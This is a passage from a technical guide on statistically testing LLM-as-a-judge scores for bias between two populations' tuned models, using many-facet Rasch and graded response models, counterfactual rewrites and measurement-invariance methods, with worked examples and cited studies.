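In the basic Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and a question's difficulty. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, describes an extension to further variables, or facets. When raters give the scores, severity is one of them:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an output the score k on a rubric item. The four terms are:

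- θ, the quality of the output
- δ, the difficulty of the item, or how hard it is to score highly on it
- α, the severity of the rater
- τₖ, the threshold for score k, or how hard the step from k − 1 to k is compared with the other steps

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores by about 2.72, and one extra logit of severity divides them by the same number. The scale has no natural zero, so Winsteps, which publishes the rater-modelling program Facets, measures severity from the average rater. A judge's severity is therefore relative to the other raters in the analysis, and a judge analysed alone would have a severity of 0 however strict it was.

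Differential rater functioning means that a rater's severity changes with the group or content it is rating. To measure this, the researcher adds an interaction term:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τₖ − β

Here β is the judge's extra severity, with one value for A-tuned outputs and another for B-tuned outputs. If β is 0.3 logits higher for B-tuned outputs, the odds of the judge giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as great for an A-tuned output as for an equally good B-tuned one.

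The number of points that outputs from B lose to a bias of 0.3 logits depends on the thresholds and the quality of the output. If the thresholds are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, an output from A whose quality is one logit above the item's difficulty and the judge's severity combined would average 3.87 points, with a 26% chance of a 5. An equally good output from B would average 3.63, about a quarter of a point lower, with an 18% chance of a 5.

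### Separating severity from quality

Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* explains how Facets estimates β. The program first fits the model without the interaction and fixes the results. It then adds up the differences between the actual and expected scores for each group, and divides the sum by the total variance that the model expects in those scores. (This is a first approximation, which the program refines.)

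Suppose the judge's scores for 100 of B's outputs total 12 points less than expected, its scores for 100 of A's total 12 points more, and the expected variance is 0.8 per score, or 80 for each set. Then β is 12/80 = 0.15 for B and −0.15 for A, a difference of 0.3. The bias is split evenly between A and B because the first stage estimates the judge's overall severity, which falls midway between its severity toward each set.

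This works only if someone other than the judge also rates the outputs. If the judge is the only rater, low scores for B's outputs lower the estimates of their quality, and β comes out near zero. Human ratings of the same outputs prevent this, but the researcher has to decide whose ratings to use. As in the crossed design, each group's ratings show the judge's bias by that group's standard. Pooling the ratings mixes the two standards and gives more weight to the larger group's.

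The raters don't all have to rate the same outputs. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of 50,070 social media comments from 11,143 people in the United States. Each person rated only 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set. The other 20 overlapped with other people's batches, so chains of shared comments linked all the raters. Without such links, a strict rater would look the same as a lenient one who happened to receive milder comments. In the example study, people from A and B could rate small batches of the 800 outputs, as long as the batches overlap across both populations.

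Kennedy and colleagues also point out that raters don't need to agree. Two people with very different severities should give the same comment different scores, and the model adjusts for this as long as each person is consistent. A judge that has low agreement with people may therefore still be usable if the only difference is that it is stricter, and it is equally strict with both sets of outputs.

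### How much human raters' severity varies

The items in Kennedy and colleagues' corpus range from whether a comment is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. Higher scores always mean more hateful, so a rater with low severity is one who flags comments readily. (With a respect rubric, a judge with low severity is generous.)

Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used this corpus to test for differential rater functioning in three ways:

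1. Fit the model separately to comments about each group, with item difficulties held constant, and compare each rater's severity in the different fits.
2. Add an interaction between each individual rater and the group that a comment is about.
3. Add an interaction between the rater's own group and the group that a comment is about.

With the first method, the median Black rater had 1.42 times the odds of choosing a more hateful answer when a comment was about Black people rather than white people, at the same level of hatefulness. The median white rater had 0.97 times the odds. The two medians differ by 0.38 logits, so a judge with a bias of 0.3 logits would differ from an even-handed judge by nearly as much as the median Black and white raters differ from each other in this corpus.

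The third method suits the crossed design of the example study because it can show whether A's raters judge B's outputs more severely than B's own raters do. In the corpus, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were all significantly more likely to find hateful content in comments about their own group. Most interactions between different groups were small and not significant, though many were estimated from few ratings.

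### Nine LLMs on the human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol gave the corpus's ten questions to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each LLM's severity on that scale.

All nine judges flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were about three times GPT-5.4's. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to flag comments less readily (r = 0.52). Severity was also the largest rater effect in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the study of essay scoring.

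When comparing two sets of outputs, interactions between judge and item matter more than a judge's overall severity, and 30 of the 90 judge-item combinations showed a significant interaction. All nine judges chose the overall label "hate speech" even more readily than their general severity predicted, but most were reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and LLMs agreed that it was violent, while 75% of humans and 11% of LLMs called it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that LLMs read the severe items more literally. They also suspect that safety training leads models to apply the general label wherever negative language appears near a mention of an identity group.

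The researchers next tested whether severity changed with the group a comment was about, using 5,990 comments and 14 groups. They found significant interactions in 82 of 126 combinations of judge and group. Even at a 10% significance level, chance alone would produce about 13.

| Comments about | Judge's threshold for hatefulness, compared with its usual one |
|---|---|
| Muslims | Lower for all nine judges |
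| Jewish people | Lower for most judges |
| Gay people | Higher for most judges |
| Black people | Generally higher for the more capable judges, lower for all the less capable ones |

These directions are relative to each judge's overall severity. A judge with a higher threshold for comments about gay people than for comments overall may still flag them more readily than most humans do, because all nine judges had a lower overall threshold than the median human.

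They are also relative to a scale that pools 11,143 raters. A lower threshold for comments about Muslims departs from that pooled standard, but it could bring a judge closer to Muslim raters if they also flag such comments more readily than other people do. The more capable judges have a higher threshold for comments about Black people, which probably takes them further from the standard of Black raters, who tended to be more sensitive to these comments in the 2022 results. The same ambiguity would arise with A and B if a researcher used one pooled human scale.

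The prompt can also change a judge's severity. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, the four least capable of the nine judges became significantly less ready to flag comments, with odds ratios of 1.31 to 1.84. Asking the questions one at a time made little difference to most judges, but MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03. Researchers should therefore estimate severity with the exact prompt the judge will use later.

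### The same ranking on a different scale

Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the model to the LLMs' ratings alone, as a developer without human ratings would have to do. The resulting LLM scale ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the LLM scale than on the human scale, so the same distance between two comments could mean different things on the two scales, even where the order was the same.

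The high correlation may be partly due to the wide range of the comments, from supportive messages to calls for mass killing. Outputs of tuned chatbots differ much less in respectfulness, so the correlation might be lower for them.

There was also a problem with the thresholds. On a working scale, each threshold should be higher than the one before. Suppose instead that the threshold between 3 and 4 is 1 logit and the threshold between 4 and 5 is 0. A 4 is then more likely than a 3 only when quality minus both difficulty and severity is above 1, and more likely than a 5 only when the same quantity is below 0. No output can meet both conditions, so 4 is never the most likely score.

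The LLMs' thresholds were in the right order for four items, including respect, but had no general order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Agreement statistics did not reveal this. For the violence item, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 among the nine LLMs, higher than the 0.697 among humans.

The problem may come partly from the items. For the human scale, researchers had already merged the five answer categories into two on all three items, and the human thresholds for the genocide item were known to be faulty. Disordered thresholds are a reason to merge categories before testing for bias, whether the raters are humans or LLMs.

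### From human comments to machine-written text

Sachdeva and Boudol's results come from one corpus of mostly English comments, all written by people. Each LLM gave only one answer per comment. The researchers think this matters little because they used so many comments, but they estimated the severities and item interactions from a reference set of only 70. The method can easily be applied to tuned models by replacing the group a comment is about with the population a model was tuned for.

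*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted one rater model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 open-weight LLMs, all for the same 1,600 machine-written news summaries from 16 systems. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, which rose to 0.69 when the comparison included only the three human experts and the seven largest LLMs.

The researchers then measured how far the actual ratings of each summary were from the ratings the model predicted. Large gaps mark cases where raters disagree or the model fits badly. The human and LLM gaps had a rank correlation of only 0.09, which barely changed when the comparison was restricted to experts and larger judges. The researchers classed a case as hard if its gap was above the median for that kind of rater.

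| Cases | Hard for humans | Hard for LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency with the article | 51% | 75% |
| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Summaries that copy sentences from the article | 39% | 52% |
| Summaries in new words | 54% | 49% |

The last two rows compare outputs by the kind of system that wrote them, which resembles a comparison between A's and B's models. But the gaps have no direction, so they can't show whether the judges favoured either kind of system. Testing that would require fitting humans and LLMs on a common scale and adding an interaction between judge and type of system.

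### Prompt versions as test items

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, analysed judges with the graded response model, which the last section mentioned as a way to test items scored from 1 to 5:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aₚ(θ − bₚₖ)))

As before, θ is the quality of the output. The subscript p identifies the version of the judge's prompt, which takes the place of an exam question. Choi and colleagues used the original prompt and three variants with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination aₚ (how sharply its scores respond to quality) and its own thresholds bₚₖ.

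The graded response model lets discrimination vary, whereas the many-facet Rasch model assumes that all raters and items respond equally strongly to quality. The graded response model also forces the thresholds into the right order, so it can't reveal the disordered thresholds that Sachdeva and Boudol found.

The first phase of the analysis uses two measures to test whether a judge is consistent, and needs no human ratings. The coefficient of variation compares how tightly outputs with the same score cluster in quality under each prompt version. It should be at most 0.10. Reliability is the share of variation in estimated quality that is not estimation error, and should be at least 0.70.

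Choi and colleagues tested seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Qwen3, and none was consistent on every criterion. On news summaries, 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and criterion met both standards, but on generated images none of the 42 did, because small changes to the prompt had too much effect. In a follow-up on dialogue, more detailed instructions tended to make judges less sensitive to the prompt. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliability to 0.90 or more for all seven judges, but a seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

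The second phase compares the judge with people. One measure is the judge's gap in estimated quality between the highest-scored and lowest-scored outputs, divided by the same gap for people. This ratio was nearly always above 1, ranging from 0.96 to 3.19 on text and from 0.86 to 4.40 on images. The other measure is the distance between the judge's and people's distributions of estimated quality. This distance was smallest for the coherence of chatbot responses (0.15 to 0.29).

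In the text tasks that Choi and colleagues examined more closely, judges' estimates of quality rose steadily with human scores, which suggests that judges and people measured the same thing on different scales. On some image tasks, the estimates levelled off or fell as human scores rose, so the judges may have been assessing something else.

The main difficulty in comparing A's and B's models is interpreting θ. The four prompts are nearly identical, so θ, the inferred quality, reflects whatever the judge's four answers have in common. If the judge penalizes B's style, it will probably do so under all four prompts, and the penalty will count as lower quality. A judge could therefore pass the first phase easily and still be badly biased.

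The second phase wouldn't reliably detect this either. Each fit sets the average quality to about 0 and its standard deviation to about 1, so a judge that is uniformly harsher than people would mainly have higher thresholds and much the same distribution of quality. Fitting A's and B's outputs separately would hide a difference between them in the same way.

To test groups, a researcher would need to make three changes:

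- Fit both sets of outputs together, letting the mean and variance of quality differ between them.
- Use the rubric items instead of prompt versions and test them for DIF, which Choi and colleagues leave to future work.
- Include human ratings of the same outputs, to expose a bias that affects every item equally.

Prompt versions could then serve as another grouping. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation, treats prompts as groups, although its models answer questions instead of judging outputs. It analysed five models under 6,005 prompt configurations and found that scores depended strongly on the prompt. A similar analysis of a judge could show whether its bias against B's outputs persists when the prompt's wording changes.

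### When to use a rater model

A rater model is better than factor analysis for comparing the judge with people from A and B. It puts the judge and the human raters on one scale, so it can detect a bias that is the same on every item, which factor analysis of the judge's item scores cannot do. It also works well with incomplete data, such as when the judge scores all 800 outputs and each person rates 25.

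Another advantage of the Rasch model when most outputs score 4 or 5 is that researchers can estimate item parameters without assuming how quality is distributed. *Package {rasch}*, the manual for a statistics package, explains that they can do this because an output's total score contains all the information the model uses about its quality.

Factor analysis is better for testing whether the items measure one quality and whether they respond to it equally strongly in both sets of outputs. The Rasch model assumes both. If the judge responded less strongly to respect in B's outputs but was equally severe towards both sets on average, β would be close to zero and the bias would go unnoticed. A researcher with enough data should therefore check the loadings first and use the rater model if they are similar.

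If the loadings differ, a researcher could instead use a model with varying slopes. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses one for judges that choose between two candidates. In that model, each judge has its own responsiveness to the shared quality (the slope) and its own shift under each test condition. A researcher could adapt the model by treating the tuning population as the condition and letting the slope vary by population too. But the model defines the shared quality as the preference that the panel of judges has in common, so detecting a bias shared by all the judges would require human ratings.

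Both kinds of rater model can also make estimates look more precise than they are. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes each rater as acting like an independent expert. But when an LLM judge scores six items in a single reply, its first score may influence the other five, and repeated runs of the same judge don't count as additional independent experts. As with the earlier tests, resampling whole tuned models gives a more realistic standard error for β.

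## Reading a failed test

A failed test shows that the judge's item scores relate to quality differently in A's and B's outputs, but not why. A developer who assumes the judge is biased may "correct" a real difference between the models.

### Four explanations and the ratings they predict

In the running example, the judge scores B's outputs 0.6 points lower than equally respectful outputs from A on item 5, "supports the user's own choice". There are at least four possible explanations:

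- **The judge is biased.** B's models support the user's choice as much as A's do, but in a style that the judge doesn't recognise.
- **The models really differ.** B's models leave less of the decision to the user, and people in both populations think this makes them less respectful. (If B's models were equally worse on everything, all six items would fall together and the test would pass.)
- **The populations mean different things by respect.** People in A want a reply to leave the decision to the user, while people in B want it to take the family's claims seriously.
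- **The rubric reflects only A's view.** People in both populations recognise attention to the family as a form of respect, but A's experts wrote the rubric and included no item for it.

Ratings from the crossed design can help distinguish these explanations if people from both populations score item 5 and give each output an overall rating for respect. The table shows idealised results. Each number is the average for A's models minus the average for B's, and the judge's gap on item 5 is always 0.6.

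| Explanation | Item 5, A's raters | Item 5, B's raters | Overall respect, A's raters | Overall respect, B's raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is biased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The models really differ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The populations mean different things by respect | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| The rubric reflects only A's view | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Without the overall ratings, we couldn't tell the last three explanations apart. The populations might also read the item differently. People in B may feel that advice to talk to a parent supports the user's choice, because it helps the user make a decision they can live with. B's raters would then see little or no gap on item 5, and the judge would be following A's reading of it.

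Real results will usually be mixed, and a test may also fail because of some other difference between the groups. In *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024) simulated a questionnaire whose items responded more strongly to the underlying attitude in older people. Region had no effect of its own, but people in one region were older on average. The usual test between regions rejected equal loadings (p = 0.003), which a researcher could easily have attributed to culture. A model that let the loadings depend on both age and region attributed the difference to age. In real answers to a questionnaire about moral views, they found the opposite, that region mattered and age did not.

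For an LLM judge, the hidden variable could be reply length. If B's models write longer replies and the judge marks long replies down on item 5, adding length to the statistical model would reveal this. The judge would still be unfair to B, because B's models would lose points for something unrelated to respect.

### Whose standard counts

Suppose the ratings show that populations A and B mean different things by respect, and each population's raters put its own models 0.3 points ahead. More data would make both estimates more precise, but it could not show which one the judge should match. To combine them, the developer has to decide how much each population counts, and that decision is not a statistical finding. Counting them equally gives a gap of zero. Weighting them by number of users, if A had 70%, would put A's models 0.12 points ahead.

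Some items do seem to have a standard that binds everybody. If a reply recommends a dangerous dose of a parent's medicine, it is dangerous in both populations, and raters who miss this have made a mistake. Developers already rely on experts for such questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that in HealthBench, a benchmark of medical responses, rubrics written by experts define the criteria. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a sensible procedure for this. The researchers first test whether experts can apply the standard consistently, and only then whether the judge reproduces the experts' agreed labels. The target is an F1 score above 0.70. (F1 combines the share of the judge's positive labels that are right with the share of the experts' positive labels that the judge finds.)

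Experts may fail the consistency test even on safety. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages on eight factors. Although they had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute calibration session, their intraclass correlations ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. They disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

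Raters agreed least on whether responses were clear about the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 on this factor. Of the 170 responses that a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help, so an average score of 3 would represent neither view.

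The researchers chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, so three typical colleagues might agree more. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about the boundaries factor in GPT-5's responses than in any other model's, so experts who agree about A's outputs may not agree about B's.

A developer could decide item by item whether an expert standard should be binding, but the consistency test needs experts from both populations. A's experts might agree with each other about "supports the user's own choice" because they share A's values. If experts from A and B score "facts correct" separately and still agree, the case for treating their answer as binding is much stronger. The developer may have to split "warns of real risks", since experts can settle whether a medicine is dangerous but not whether a family rift counts as a risk.

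Even a good standard may lack authority with the people it affects. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people accept rules as rightful when the rules come from sources they see as speaking for them, and that good performance alone doesn't achieve this. A standard can become dominant without anyone arguing that it has this authority. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the example of the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, which researchers came to accept as the standard for toxicity even though it relies on an automated scorer with known limitations and biases. Developers who reuse a rubric because everyone else does may be choosing A's standard without noticing.

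### Holding the substance fixed

A counterfactual check can show whether the judge reacts to style. The researcher rewrites an output so that the substance stays the same but the wording changes, and has the judge score both versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased judge as one for which

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)]

Here x is what the judge reads, T is a rewrite that preserves the facts and logic of the answer, s is the score and E is the average. Calculating the difference requires no human ratings. Both versions come from the same output, so the difference can't be due to a real difference between A's and B's models.

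Suppose one of B's models tells the user, "You owe it to your father to talk to him before you accept." A rewrite might be, "It's your decision, and talking to your father before you accept would help you make it." Both versions give the same practical advice. If the judge scores the rewrite higher on "facts correct", the framing has clearly affected the score. A higher score on "supports the user's own choice" is harder to interpret, because many people would say the rewrite does support the user's choice more. For items like this, people from both populations should also score the two versions.

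*Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts* (Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to 5,875 essays by American school students. GPT-4o scored the content from 0 to 100, with instructions to ignore language errors. An algorithm altered the essays by introducing spelling errors, Spanish nouns ("Tierra" for "Earth"), Spanish words that resemble English ones ("océano") or mixed phrases ("en la Earth"). Each change affected 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the eligible words. GPT-4o also scored every original essay twice, to show how much its scores varied when the text stayed the same.

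On average, the altered versions' scores fell further below the original scores than the repeat scores did, except among the lowest-scoring essays. The drop tended to grow with the number of changes. Spelling errors had the largest effect, partly because any word could be misspelled but only nouns could be translated.

Most kinds of change lowered scores in the lowest-scoring group too, relative to the repeat scores of the unaltered essays. A very low first score is partly bad luck, so both the altered and unaltered essays scored higher the second time, but the altered ones improved by less. Without the repeat scores, the changes would seem to have raised these essays' scores.

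Scores in this group also became more erratic. When 40% of eligible words were replaced by similar Spanish ones, one essay's score rose from 0.15 to 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and another's fell from 0.45 to 0. These are among the most extreme cases, and GPT-4o scored each altered essay only once, so some of the change is probably random. Still, students receive individual scores, so even if the average effect is small, some students could receive much lower scores.

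Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial Spanglish may not resemble what bilingual students write. When a language model does the rewriting, it may change more than the researcher wants. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses GPT-4 rewrites meant to add only formatting or references, and warns that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of LLM reviewers of scientific papers, gives the rewriting model rules for preserving content and then checks that the content did not change.

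*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that noise in spelling and punctuation can create apparent bias in judges' measurements. A researcher should therefore include a placebo rewrite, which paraphrases the output without changing its value framing. If the new framing raises the score on item 5 by 0.5 points and the placebo raises it by 0.2, only 0.3 points are due to the framing. The researcher can also rewrite A's outputs in B's style, which should lower their scores if the judge prefers A's framing.

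### When a biased judge passes

As the factor analysis example showed, a bias that is equal on all items looks like a real difference in quality. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, found an apparent real-world case in the European Social Survey. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust in other people and in political institutions dropped in those countries and recovered when interviews resumed. Countries that kept their interviewers saw no such drop. The likely reason is that people give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer.

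Scores from the two kinds of country were therefore not comparable in that round, but an approximate invariance test didn't detect the problem. It found that a smaller share of parameters differed between countries in that round than in the round before or after. For political trust, the share was 18.3%, compared with 27.1% before and 23.0% after. For trust in other people, it was 6.9%, compared with 7.6% before and 11.4% after.

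A halo effect, in which a judge's overall impression influences its score on every item, can make a detectable bias undetectable. If a complete halo spread the example's penalty on items 5 and 6 evenly across all items, each would lose 0.2 points. B's average would be just as wrong, but the scalar model would fit perfectly. The halo would also produce a single strong factor in both groups, which would look like excellent evidence that the rubric measures one quality.

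*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports scores that fit this description. Four judges compared models' answers on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. They rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, even though a stylish answer, for example, can be unsafe. The ratings on these criteria also left 26.2% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it didn't reason first.

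Good models may do well on every criterion, and the study had no human scores on the same criteria to show how much of the correlation is real. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models, so asking for all the scores at once can't fully explain the correlation.

*LLM Judges as Raters* provides the missing human comparison for essays. The study pre-registered its hypotheses and analysis before collecting any data. Twelve judges then scored 977 Brazilian essays three times each, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 American essays. The study measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that remained after accounting for essay quality and judge severity.

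When judges and trained human raters scored the same American essays on the same traits, the judges showed less halo than the human raters. In the planned comparison, the judges had seemed to show more, at 0.26 against 0.15, but their figure came from the Brazilian essays and the humans' from two sets of American ones.

| Essays | Judges' median halo | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| American, set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
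| American, set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The author ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result, and considers the question unresolved. But human raters clearly aren't free of halo, so agreement between people and a judge on every item doesn't prove that either assesses the items separately. In a further test, sending each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo, from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests as its main method for this reason.

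The audit also found that judges' severity shifted significantly in all five changes of version it tested. On the Brazilian exam's scale from 0 to 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A shift of 133 points is equivalent to about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. If a developer scored A's models before such a change and B's models after it, the shift would look like a difference between the models.

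An invariance test of one version therefore gives little evidence about the next. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Correlation with human scores is a poor substitute for this check, because it was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 judges even though their average scores differed by up to 219 points.

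Good reliability can also give false reassurance. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) studied KR-20, a coefficient that rises when pass-or-fail items rank outputs consistently. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions by including or omitting statements from a ten-item checklist, so the correct verdicts were known. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

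The near-identical figures are partly a coincidence. Random errors at the same rate would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it again. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu similarly criticises Choi and colleagues' minimum reliability of 0.70 for judges, because reliability depends partly on the outputs being judged.

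Zhu tested only one judge on artificial answers, but the argument doesn't depend on the judge. The judge may be less accurate on B's outputs even if their reliability equals that of A's, and lower reliability on B's outputs may only mean that B's models are more alike. Only comparing Haiku's verdicts with the correct ones revealed what kind of errors it made. It accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

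A biased judge may pass the test in a small study because the study can't detect the bias. In the example, the difference between the gap on item 5 and the average gap on items 1 to 4 has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.33 points after adjusting for clustering, so an estimated bias of zero would be compatible with a real bias of 0.3 points. The researcher should decide in advance how large a bias would matter and call the result a pass only if the interval excludes a bias that large.

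### When a usable judge fails

LLM judges can score so many outputs that even a tiny bias can become statistically significant. With 40,000 independent outputs per population, a bias of 0.02 points on one item would be significant (p ≈ 0.01), although it would change the six-item average by only 0.003 points. Meng and colleagues warn about this in their own study, where all 16 comparisons between original and altered essays were significant.

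Some statisticians think researchers take failed tests too seriously. *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2023) argues that group comparisons can be valid without invariance. Bratt's data partly support this. With over half a million respondents, chi-square tests rejected equal loadings and equal intercepts across countries, yet simple country averages correlated at 0.98 or more with scores that adjusted for the differences. Some comparisons over time had lower correlations, down to 0.79 for political trust in Belgium. A high correlation also can't reveal an error that affects both sets of scores, such as one caused by the change from interviews to questionnaires.

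The ends of the scale can also cause failures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the variance of the scores can't exceed (5 − mean)(mean − 1), which is 3 for a mean of 4.0 but only 0.39 for a mean of 4.9. A group whose outputs nearly all score 5 will therefore have weaker relations between items, even if the judge treats both groups alike. *Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) considers this a main source of failed tests in international surveys. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues) replies that several of the first paper's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The ends of the scale can't explain the failure in the running example, where the means on items 5 and 6 are about 3.5 for A and 2.9 for B, but they could explain one where most outputs score 4 or 5.

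Testing many items and populations also produces false alarms. Five populations form ten pairs, so testing every pair on six items takes 60 tests. At a 5% significance level, a fair judge will fail about three of them by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0008 here.

The essay audit tested whether adjusting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people, and found 16 pairs of judges that swapped places. The largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, but with 66 pairs to search, chance alone could produce one of up to about 0.107. Without correcting for the number of pairs, the audit could have mistaken these swaps for a real effect. It reported no effect, but noted that the test could have missed real swaps smaller than that threshold.

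Repeating the test on new prompts before rewriting a failed item also helps, because the fault may not appear in the next set of outputs. When Bratt compared the same 12 countries over 11 rounds of the survey, some items failed repeatedly, such as trust in the legal system in Finland, but many other failures changed from round to round.

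## Scoring and reporting when equivalence fails

If an item fails again on new prompts, the developer's options for handling the scores depend on which level of invariance failed and why.

| Problem | Options |
|---|---|
| The items don't measure one common quality in both sets of outputs (configural failure) | Write a new rubric, or score each population's models separately |
| A few items have different loadings or intercepts | Revise or drop them, or let their parameters differ |
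| Many items differ slightly across many populations | Use alignment optimisation |
| The judge is biased, perhaps on every item | Correct its scores with human ratings from each population |
| The populations mean different things by the quality | Report separate scores, or score something else |

### A few faulty items

Suppose human ratings have confirmed that the judge in the running example scores B's outputs 0.6 points too low on items 5 and 6. The simplest remedy is to drop those items and score all the models on items 1 to 4.

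| Real difference in quality | Items used | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 3.50 | 3.30 |
| None | 1 to 4 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| B's models 0.2 units better | All six | 3.50 | 3.46 |
| B's models 0.2 units better | 1 to 4 | 3.50 | 3.66 |

When the models are equally good, the spurious gap of 0.2 points disappears. When B's models are better, they now score higher, and dividing the 0.16-point gap by the loading of 0.8 gives the true difference of 0.2 units.

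Scores based on four items are noisier. The reliability of an output's average falls from 0.80 to 0.73, which matters more for choosing between individual outputs than for comparing group averages.

The bigger loss is that the score no longer covers two qualities central to respectful guidance: "supports the user's own choice" (item 5) and "avoids moral instruction" (item 6). A reply could now answer the question accurately, acknowledge the parent's illness, warn of the risks and then order the user to stay at home without losing a point. The developer should give the four-item score a narrower name, such as "accurate and considerate advice", and state that it doesn't cover respect for the user's choice.

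A partially invariant model keeps all six items, holding the intercepts of items 1 to 4 equal across A and B and letting those of items 5 and 6 differ. In the example, the model would estimate the 0.6-point deduction and adjust for it, so all six items would help rank B's models against each other. But the comparison between A and B would still depend on items 1 to 4 alone. If B's models really leave less of the decision to the user, the adjustment would remove that difference too.

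Dropping or freeing items works only if the analyst has identified the right ones. If the judge had instead scored B's models 0.6 points too high on items 1 to 4, B's models would really be 0.75 units worse.

If an item's wording caused the failure, the developer can rewrite the item. Item 5 might become "leaves the decision to the user, whether or not the reply also discusses the family". The judge may still apply the new wording unequally, so the developer has to test it on new outputs.

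### Many populations and alignment optimisation

Freeing items one at a time becomes unmanageable with many populations. Marsh, Guo and colleagues, in *What to do When Scalar Invariance Fails*, analysed a survey of 249,840 15-year-olds in 30 countries, with 44 questions about eight aspects of motivation in science. Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the CFI by only 0.006, but also requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another 0.040, so metric invariance held and scalar invariance failed.

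Analysts usually choose which parameters to free by using a modification index, which estimates how much χ² would fall if one parameter could differ between groups. They free the parameter with the largest index, refit the model and repeat until the fit is acceptable. In this survey, more than 400 of the indices for intercepts alone were above 100. Marsh and colleagues object that the stepwise search fits chance patterns in the data, and that a good fit doesn't guarantee correct group averages.

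They recommend alignment optimisation, which is unrelated to AI alignment. It works as follows:

1. Fit the configural model, with separate loadings and intercepts in every group and each group's quality set to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Keep one group's mean and variance fixed, and choose the others so that the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible overall. This leaves the model's fit unchanged.
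3. Compare the groups' estimated means and list the parameters that still differ.

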